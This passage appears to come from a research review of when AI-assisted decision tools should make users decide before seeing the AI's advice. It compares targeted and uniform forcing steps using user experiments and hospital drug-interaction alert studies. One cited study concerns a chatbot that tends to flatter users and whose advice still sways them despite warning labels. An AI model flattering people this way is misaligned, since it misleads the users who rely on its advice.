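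No experiment yet seems to test directly whether users of AI systems read a missing forcing step as a sign of safety, though one may exist in a neighbouring field under another name. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) comes fairly close. Participants looked for faults with help from an AI system that could highlight suspicious areas. When it correctly reported no fault, and so highlighted nothing, people agreed faster than they did with a version that never used highlights. But they did not miss more of the faults that the AI overlooked. According to the paper, the AI's unreliability may have kept them alert.

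Some earlier results suggest the opposite. In Villavicencio and colleagues' study, highlighting uncertain words made people accept more wrong answers. One user of U-Lens would not have checked anything the system left unmarked. In Swaroop and colleagues' alien game, careful participants followed the remaining advice more readily when the software hid the uncertain advice. None of these systems warned people with a forcing step.

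A direct test would compare how often people accept the same missed errors (AI errors that don't trigger forcing) when the software forces other cases and when it forces none. To detect a rise in acceptance from 60% to 67%, researchers would need roughly 800 decisions on missed errors in each group. They would have to plant these errors, because only 60 of every 1,000 cases in the worked example are missed errors, and waiting for enough to occur naturally would take more than 13,000 decisions per group.

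The worked example borrows its ratio from the headline experiments and sets that rise at a third of the 20-point effect of forcing. This would lead to four more bad decisions among the 60 missed errors. When b is zero, the net gain from targeting would fall from 28 to 24, compared with 40 from uniform forcing. When b is 5 points, people would also accept about 11 more of the right outputs at the same ratio, so the spillover would do more good than harm unless a missed error was at least 2.7 times as bad as a wrong rejection. The implied truth effect is therefore a reason for a hospital that fears missed errors above all to prefer uniform forcing, but a much weaker one for an organisation that weighs both mistakes equally.

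### Warning users and forcing cases at random

The simplest reply is to tell users that the trigger misses errors. Pennycook and colleagues in effect tried this before their second experiment, when they told the group that would see only "FALSE" stamps that an unstamped headline might be either true or unchecked. More than a third of the group still concluded that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines.

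General warnings about AI have had limited effects too. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), people read paragraphs of advice with various disclaimers. Trust averaged 3.94 out of 5 over 378 ratings, and participants generally found the advice credible whatever the disclaimer. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) had people discuss a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Labels disclosing this tendency slightly lowered trust in the chatbot but did little to reduce the influence of its advice. A label that only identified the chatbot as an AI had no detectable effect.

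Neither experiment involved a trigger, and a specific figure might work better than a general disclaimer. The software could show clinicians that the AI is wrong in about 9 of every 100 unforced cases. That should at least correct those who assume the error rate is close to zero, but someone would have to test whether it changes which AI outputs they accept.

Another reply is to force some unflagged cases at random, so that users cannot treat the step as a reliable sign of trouble. But random selection leaves the error rate in the remaining unforced cases at 8.6%, so a user who reasons correctly has no reason to trust those outputs less. For a missing step to give users no information, the software would have to force flagged and unflagged cases at the same rate, which would make the trigger useless.

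When b is 5 points, random forcing would also cause more bad decisions than it prevents, like the random checks considered earlier. Forcing a small share of cases might still keep people in the habit of checking, as the mixed help in Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment seems to have done. None of the experiments described above tested random forcing for this purpose.

### When people stop paying attention

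Defenders of targeting can also reply that uniform forcing may become less effective with repetition. In the worked example, users would face the step 1,000 times instead of 300, and they have more reason to hurry through it because the AI is right four times out of five. Anthropic's testers blocked far fewer dangerous commands after dozens of approval prompts.

Even a moderate loss of attention from repetition could make targeted forcing the better option. If the effect of uniform forcing fell from 20 points to below 14 while the rarer step kept its full effect, targeted forcing would avert more bad decisions even with b at zero. With a spillover of the size found for headlines, the effect of uniform forcing would have to fall below 12 points.

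Whether that happens probably depends on the step. People can approve a command without reading it, but clinicians who must answer before seeing the AI's answer have to produce a diagnosis, and a careless one would show up in the hospital's records. The nutrition experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts, since participants answered only 13 questions in each condition, and a clinician might face that many decisions in a morning.

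## Targeted and uniform forcing compared on accuracy, time and annoyance

Whether targeted forcing is better than uniform forcing depends on time and annoyance as well as accuracy. A full comparison would also measure time, workload and preference in the test described earlier, in which the same step appears always, when a trigger fires, at random or never. No published experiment seems to have done this.

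Accuracy is harder to compare than time or annoyance. To claim that targeted forcing preserves the accuracy of uniform forcing, researchers have to rule out a meaningful loss, and a result of "no significant difference" doesn't do that. If people are right 80% of the time under both policies, a study needs about 6,300 decisions in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of two percentage points. A saving of ten or fifteen seconds per decision is much easier to detect, so researchers will probably have evidence about time first.

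### Small pilots with a promising trade-off

The studies that come closest to this comparison use the alien game described earlier. *Adaptive interventions for both accuracy and time in AI-assisted human decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) described small pilots, and *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) reported larger experiments.

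Each pilot had only 15 to 20 participants, and the researchers reported no p-values. Compared with working without AI, people answered each question 13 seconds faster when they saw the advice first, with about the same accuracy. Deciding before seeing the advice added 9 seconds and raised accuracy by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Overreliance was 48% when people saw the advice first and 14% when they decided first.

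Nearly all of the improvement came from hard questions, where people have to rule out many other medicines to confirm the best one. Deciding first raised accuracy by 0.17 on those and by 0.02 on easy ones. That suggests a simple trigger, which is to make people decide first only when the question is hard. If half the questions are hard, the pilots imply these results relative to no AI:

| Policy | Change in accuracy | Change in time per question |
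|---|---|---|
| Advice first on every question | About 0 | −13 s |
| Decide first on every question | +0.095 | +8.5 s |
| Decide first on hard questions, advice first on easy ones | +0.065 | −1 s |

The uniform policy's accuracy gain of 0.095 is the average of 0.17 on hard questions and 0.02 on easy ones. Under the targeted policy, the average gain falls to 0.065 because seeing the advice first lowered accuracy on easy questions by about 0.04. Targeting would therefore keep about two-thirds of the accuracy gain and take 9.5 seconds less per question. Over 60 patients, that would save nine and a half minutes and lose the equivalent of about two correct prescriptions.

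These figures were calculated from noisy pilot studies, and no group actually worked under the targeted policy. The researchers also wrote the questions and knew in advance which were hard, while a hospital would have to estimate which cases are hard and would sometimes be wrong.

The pilots give a clue about why deciding first helped. In one variation, people answered and then saw the AI's explanation without its recommendation. Swaroop and colleagues report that these participants took longer than people with no AI but were about as accurate. Apparently, slowing down was not enough, and people also needed a recommendation to compare with their own answer.

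### Larger experiments with a smaller benefit

The main experiment in 2024 had 316 participants, who each played for 20 minutes. Some had no AI, some always saw the advice first, some always decided before seeing it, and some got a random mixture of all three. Half worked under time pressure, with one timer for the whole session and another that suggested how long to spend on each alien. The best medicine scored 1, a less effective one 0.5 and a wrong one 0.

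| Group | Accuracy, no timer | Time, no timer | Overreliance, no timer | Accuracy, timer | Time, timer | Overreliance, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 86 s | – | 0.51 | 44 s | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 76 s | 41% | 0.74 | 41 s | 59% |
| Decide first | 0.79 | 79 s | 36% | 0.76 | 55 s | 44% |
| Random mixture | 0.73 | 76 s | 50% | 0.73 | 54 s | 44% |

These results only partly confirm the pilots. Under time pressure, people who decided before seeing the advice took 14 seconds longer and overrelied less than people who saw the advice first. Both differences were statistically significant. But their accuracy was only 0.02 higher, which was not significant. Seeing the advice first also improved accuracy considerably over having no AI, whereas in the pilots it made almost no difference.

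Without a timer, deciding first took only 3 seconds longer, and the three groups with AI did not differ significantly in accuracy, time or overreliance. The timer cut 35 seconds from each question for people who saw the advice first but only 24 seconds for people who decided first. The time added by deciding first therefore depended on how fast people would otherwise have gone.

The drop in overreliance from 59% to 44% could not have raised accuracy by much. The AI recommended something other than the best medicine on 40% of questions, so a 15-point drop affects 6% of all questions. Its faulty suggestions scored 0.25 on average. Even if everyone who stopped following one had found the best medicine instead, accuracy would have risen by only about 0.045.

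Policies can be compared by the extra time they take for each additional correct decision. In the pilots, the uniform policy of deciding first on every question took just under four extra minutes per additional correct prescription, compared with seeing the advice first. The targeted policy would have taken about three. In the larger experiment, under time pressure, the uniform policy took nearly 12. The true figure could be much lower, or the policy might not improve accuracy, because the measured gain of 0.02 is within the margin of error.

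Even the smaller delay might be too long for an emergency room. At the speeds in the experiment, someone who decided before seeing the advice would treat about 22 aliens in 20 minutes, compared with about 29 for someone who saw the advice first. If patients get worse while they wait, the delay harms people whose own diagnosis was never in doubt.

Forcing may have a larger effect in other settings than it did in the game. Swaroop and colleagues point out that unfamiliar logic puzzles may make people think slowly anyway, which leaves less for a forcing step to add. The stakes in the game were also low.

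### What happened when people faced the step only sometimes

The random mixture is the closest to a random-forcing group, although its participants also received no advice on some questions. It shows how people handle a forcing step that appears only some of the time.

People who had to decide first on only some questions seem to have taken longer on those questions than people who decided first every time. Under time pressure, they took 66 seconds, compared with 55 for the other group. Without a timer, the figures were 95 and 79 seconds. The groups were small, so these gaps could be due to chance. A plausible explanation is that people who always decide first can settle into a routine, while people who do so occasionally have to change how they work.

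If that effect is real, targeting saves less time than the number of interruptions suggests. For example, if a trigger fired on 30% of questions under time pressure, the average time per question would be about 45 seconds based on people who always had the same kind of help, 10 seconds less than under uniform forcing. Based on the times from the mixture, the average would be about 50 seconds, a saving of only 5 seconds.

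The mixture also affected the questions without a forcing step. When there was no timer and bad advice appeared immediately, people in this group followed it significantly more often than people who always saw the advice first. The researchers call this a scarcity effect, because people seem to rely more on advice when they get it less often.

This effect is relevant to the fear that targeting makes people careless on unforced cases, but the explanation is different because the software chose the help at random, so the absence of a forcing step did not imply that the advice was safe. The effect may also have come from the questions with no advice rather than those with a forcing step. It disappeared under time pressure, perhaps because people were already following so much bad advice.

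An earlier experiment in the same paper gave less favourable results for mixing. Under time pressure, the mixture group's accuracy was 0.65, significantly lower than the 0.72 for people who saw the advice first and the 0.75 for those who decided first. The experiment's 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer, and after working under the timer, they stayed fast in later blocks without one. A hospital that tested forcing policies by switching the same clinicians between them could likewise find that behaviour under one policy carries over to the next.

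### A possible trigger that still needs a test

Swaroop and colleagues also looked for cases where deciding first was worth the time. They divided the people who had the random mixture under time pressure into those who overrelied more and those who overrelied less. On hard questions, the overreliers' accuracy was 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they decided first. On easy questions, they were about as accurate either way and faster with the advice first. The other participants gained little accuracy from deciding first, and on hard questions they were faster when they didn't.

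This suggests forcing only overreliers, and only on hard questions. If half the users are overreliers and half the questions are hard, the software would apply forcing to a quarter of decisions and raise average accuracy by about 0.04, twice the improvement from forcing everyone on every question in the main experiment.

However, the researchers found this pattern by exploring the data from one group of about 45 people, so the estimate is probably too high. Their 2025 experiment did not test it, because its policy hid uncertain advice from overreliers instead of making them decide first. The pattern is consistent with the pilots, where the step was most useful on hard questions, so it is worth testing in a proper trial.

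### Interrupting doctors only for dangerous drug combinations

Hospitals have compared selective and general interruptions on a much larger scale. When a doctor orders a drug that could react badly with another one the patient takes, the prescribing software shows an alert. Some systems treat all alerts alike, while others use tiers, interrupting strongly for severe interactions and weakly or not at all for minor ones.

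Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, examined 71,350 alerts over a year at two American teaching hospitals. Both hospitals used the same service to check for drug interactions, but only one tiered its alerts by severity.

| Alerts accepted | With tiers | Without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
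| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

The 100% figure does not show whether doctors thought harder, because the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers were hard stops, which prevented the doctor from ordering both drugs. The result for moderate alerts is more informative, since doctors could override those. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide that presents the same comparison, suggests that fewer interruptions had left doctors less tired of alerts. But the hospitals had different doctors and patients, and their alerts differed in design as well as number.

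Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston changed its software, which allows a comparison within one hospital. The old system blocked the most dangerous drug combinations, required a reason before a doctor could override a moderate alert, and showed minor interactions as a line of text. Requiring a reason is the part most like cognitive forcing. The new system interrupted doctors for all three kinds but did not require a reason, and let them dismiss several alerts with one click.

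Wright, Aaron and colleagues (2018), in *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, compared the six months before and after the change in the hospital's outpatient clinics. Interruptions rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 drug orders, and the share that doctors accepted fell from 30.7% to 6.2%. Multiplying these figures gives about 0.6 accepted alerts per 100 orders before the change and 0.7 after, so the hospital interrupted its doctors more than five times as often for nearly the same number of changed orders.

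The changes differed, though. Under the old system, doctors cancelled one of the drugs in all 56 alerts about ciprofloxacin with tizanidine, because they had no choice. Under the new system, they did so in 8 of 37. Acceptance of the moderate alert about citalopram with omeprazole fell from 29.6% to 8.9%. Since these comparisons use the same drug pairs before and after, an increase in trivial alerts cannot fully explain the drop.

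The hospital later stopped showing the least severe alerts unless doctors asked for them. This halved interruptions from interaction alerts, but acceptance rose only from 9.1% to 12.7% for the most severe alerts and from 6.9% to 9.2% for moderate ones. Wright and colleagues conclude that fatigue was real but that the design of the alerts probably mattered more, especially the loss of clear differences between tiers. To support this, they cite the 2009 study as a before-and-after comparison, but it compared two hospitals, so it is weaker evidence than they suggest. The new alerts also appeared later, when the doctor was about to sign the order.

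*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes a similar change at a medical center in Baltimore. The researchers looked at orders that set off only one alert, so they could see which alert a doctor was responding to. Single interaction alerts fell from 19,217 to 4,461 over five months, and acceptance rose from 2.1% to 3.9%.

That rise does not show that doctors paid more attention to severe alerts, because the researchers could not separate severe from intermediate alerts in the earlier period. If doctors had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and about 1.5% of intermediate ones, removing the intermediate alerts would have produced the same increase. Doctors also paid no more attention to other kinds of alerts. Acceptance of warnings about duplicate drugs stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy warnings fell from 21.4% to 17.9%.

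These studies suggest that fewer interruptions alone may not make targeted forcing much more effective. Asking people for a reason may work better than letting them dismiss the step with a click, but none of the hospitals tested this by changing only that step.

### Why accepting an alert differs from deciding correctly

Doctors are often right to override an alert, because the patient may have taken both drugs safely for years or the doctor may already be monitoring for the side effect. According to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a review, doctors in intensive care override about 90% of interaction alerts, and about 84% of those overrides seem appropriate. If both figures apply to the same alerts, doctors are right to override about 76 of every 100. Getting them to accept all 100 would raise the acceptance rate to 100% but cause at least 76 unnecessary changes.

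The pattern is similar outside intensive care. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* finds that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. The rest either concerned problems the doctors had already dealt with or did not matter for that patient.

Restricting alerts to severe interactions does not necessarily fix this. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides made a recommendation in only 3.2% of cases. One combination of two kinds of blood thinner caused almost half of all the alerts. The trigger selected cases by how bad an interaction could be but took too little account of whether the particular patient was at risk. A forcing trigger based only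 on stakes would have the same weakness.

Alerts also have a different aim from cognitive forcing. An alert is advice from software and counts as a success when the doctor follows it, whereas a forcing step is meant to make people reject advice when it is wrong. Hospital records can therefore show whether people respond to a selective interruption, but not whether a forcing step would help them judge an AI's diagnosis.

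Stronger evidence comes from a multicentre intensive care trial with 9,887 patients, described in the same review, that measured what doctors prescribed. The software showed alerts only for high-risk drug combinations, and the number of these combinations that patients received fell by 12–14%. Patients also had shorter stays, and staff appropriately monitored more of the high-risk combinations that doctors still used.

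The nine units in the trial switched to the new alerts in random order, which makes other explanations for the result less likely than in the before-and-after studies. But only five units had shown interaction alerts before, so the comparison mixes the effect of having fewer alerts with the effect of having alerts at all. Fewer risky combinations also do not necessarily mean less harm, since some of those combinations are the right treatment.

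### Annoyance

Part of the case for targeting is that people will resent a rare forcing step less than a constant one. This is plausible, but no study seems to have asked people to rate both versions of the same step. The 2024 experiments, which had the best data on time, reported no ratings of workload or annoyance.

The ratings described earlier compare uniform or targeted forcing with other designs, but not with each other. Ma and colleagues' participants still found targeted forcing more complex, so they noticed the extra step even when it was used selectively. Adaptive help received better ratings in the studies of learned policies, but it included much more than forcing.

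Research on alerts does not establish how many interruptions people will tolerate. *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users* notes that there is little evidence on how many irrelevant alerts prescribers can tolerate. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, another review, cites a study in British hospitals in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses who got fewer than 10. But nurses on busier wards may both get more alerts and be more tired.

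Annoyance may depend on both how often the interruptions come and whether they seem justified. A clinician might accept ten forced decisions a day if most involve real doubt, but resent three if none do. A trial should therefore ask people to rate the whole policy after they have used it for a while, and record whether they try to get around the forced decisions.

### Which studies measured what

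No trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have given one group a forcing step on every decision and another group the same step only when a trigger fired. Srinivasan and Thomason's "always" groups came close, but they saw explanations on every disagreement instead of having to pause on every problem. The hospital studies compared general with selective interruptions but recorded which alerts doctors accepted, not whether those decisions were correct.

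In the table, a dash means that a study's main results do not include the item.

| Study | Accuracy | Time | Annoyance or workload | Step on every decision | Step on selected decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues, 2021 | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Noti and Chen, 2022 | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Ma and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Swaroop and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
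| Swaroop and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | At random only |
| Collins and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025 | Yes | – | – | Explanations only | Yes |
| Chen and Gero, 2026 | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Paterno and colleagues, 2009 (alerts) | Acceptance only | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Wright and colleagues, 2018 (alerts) | Acceptance only | – | Number of alerts | Yes | Yes |
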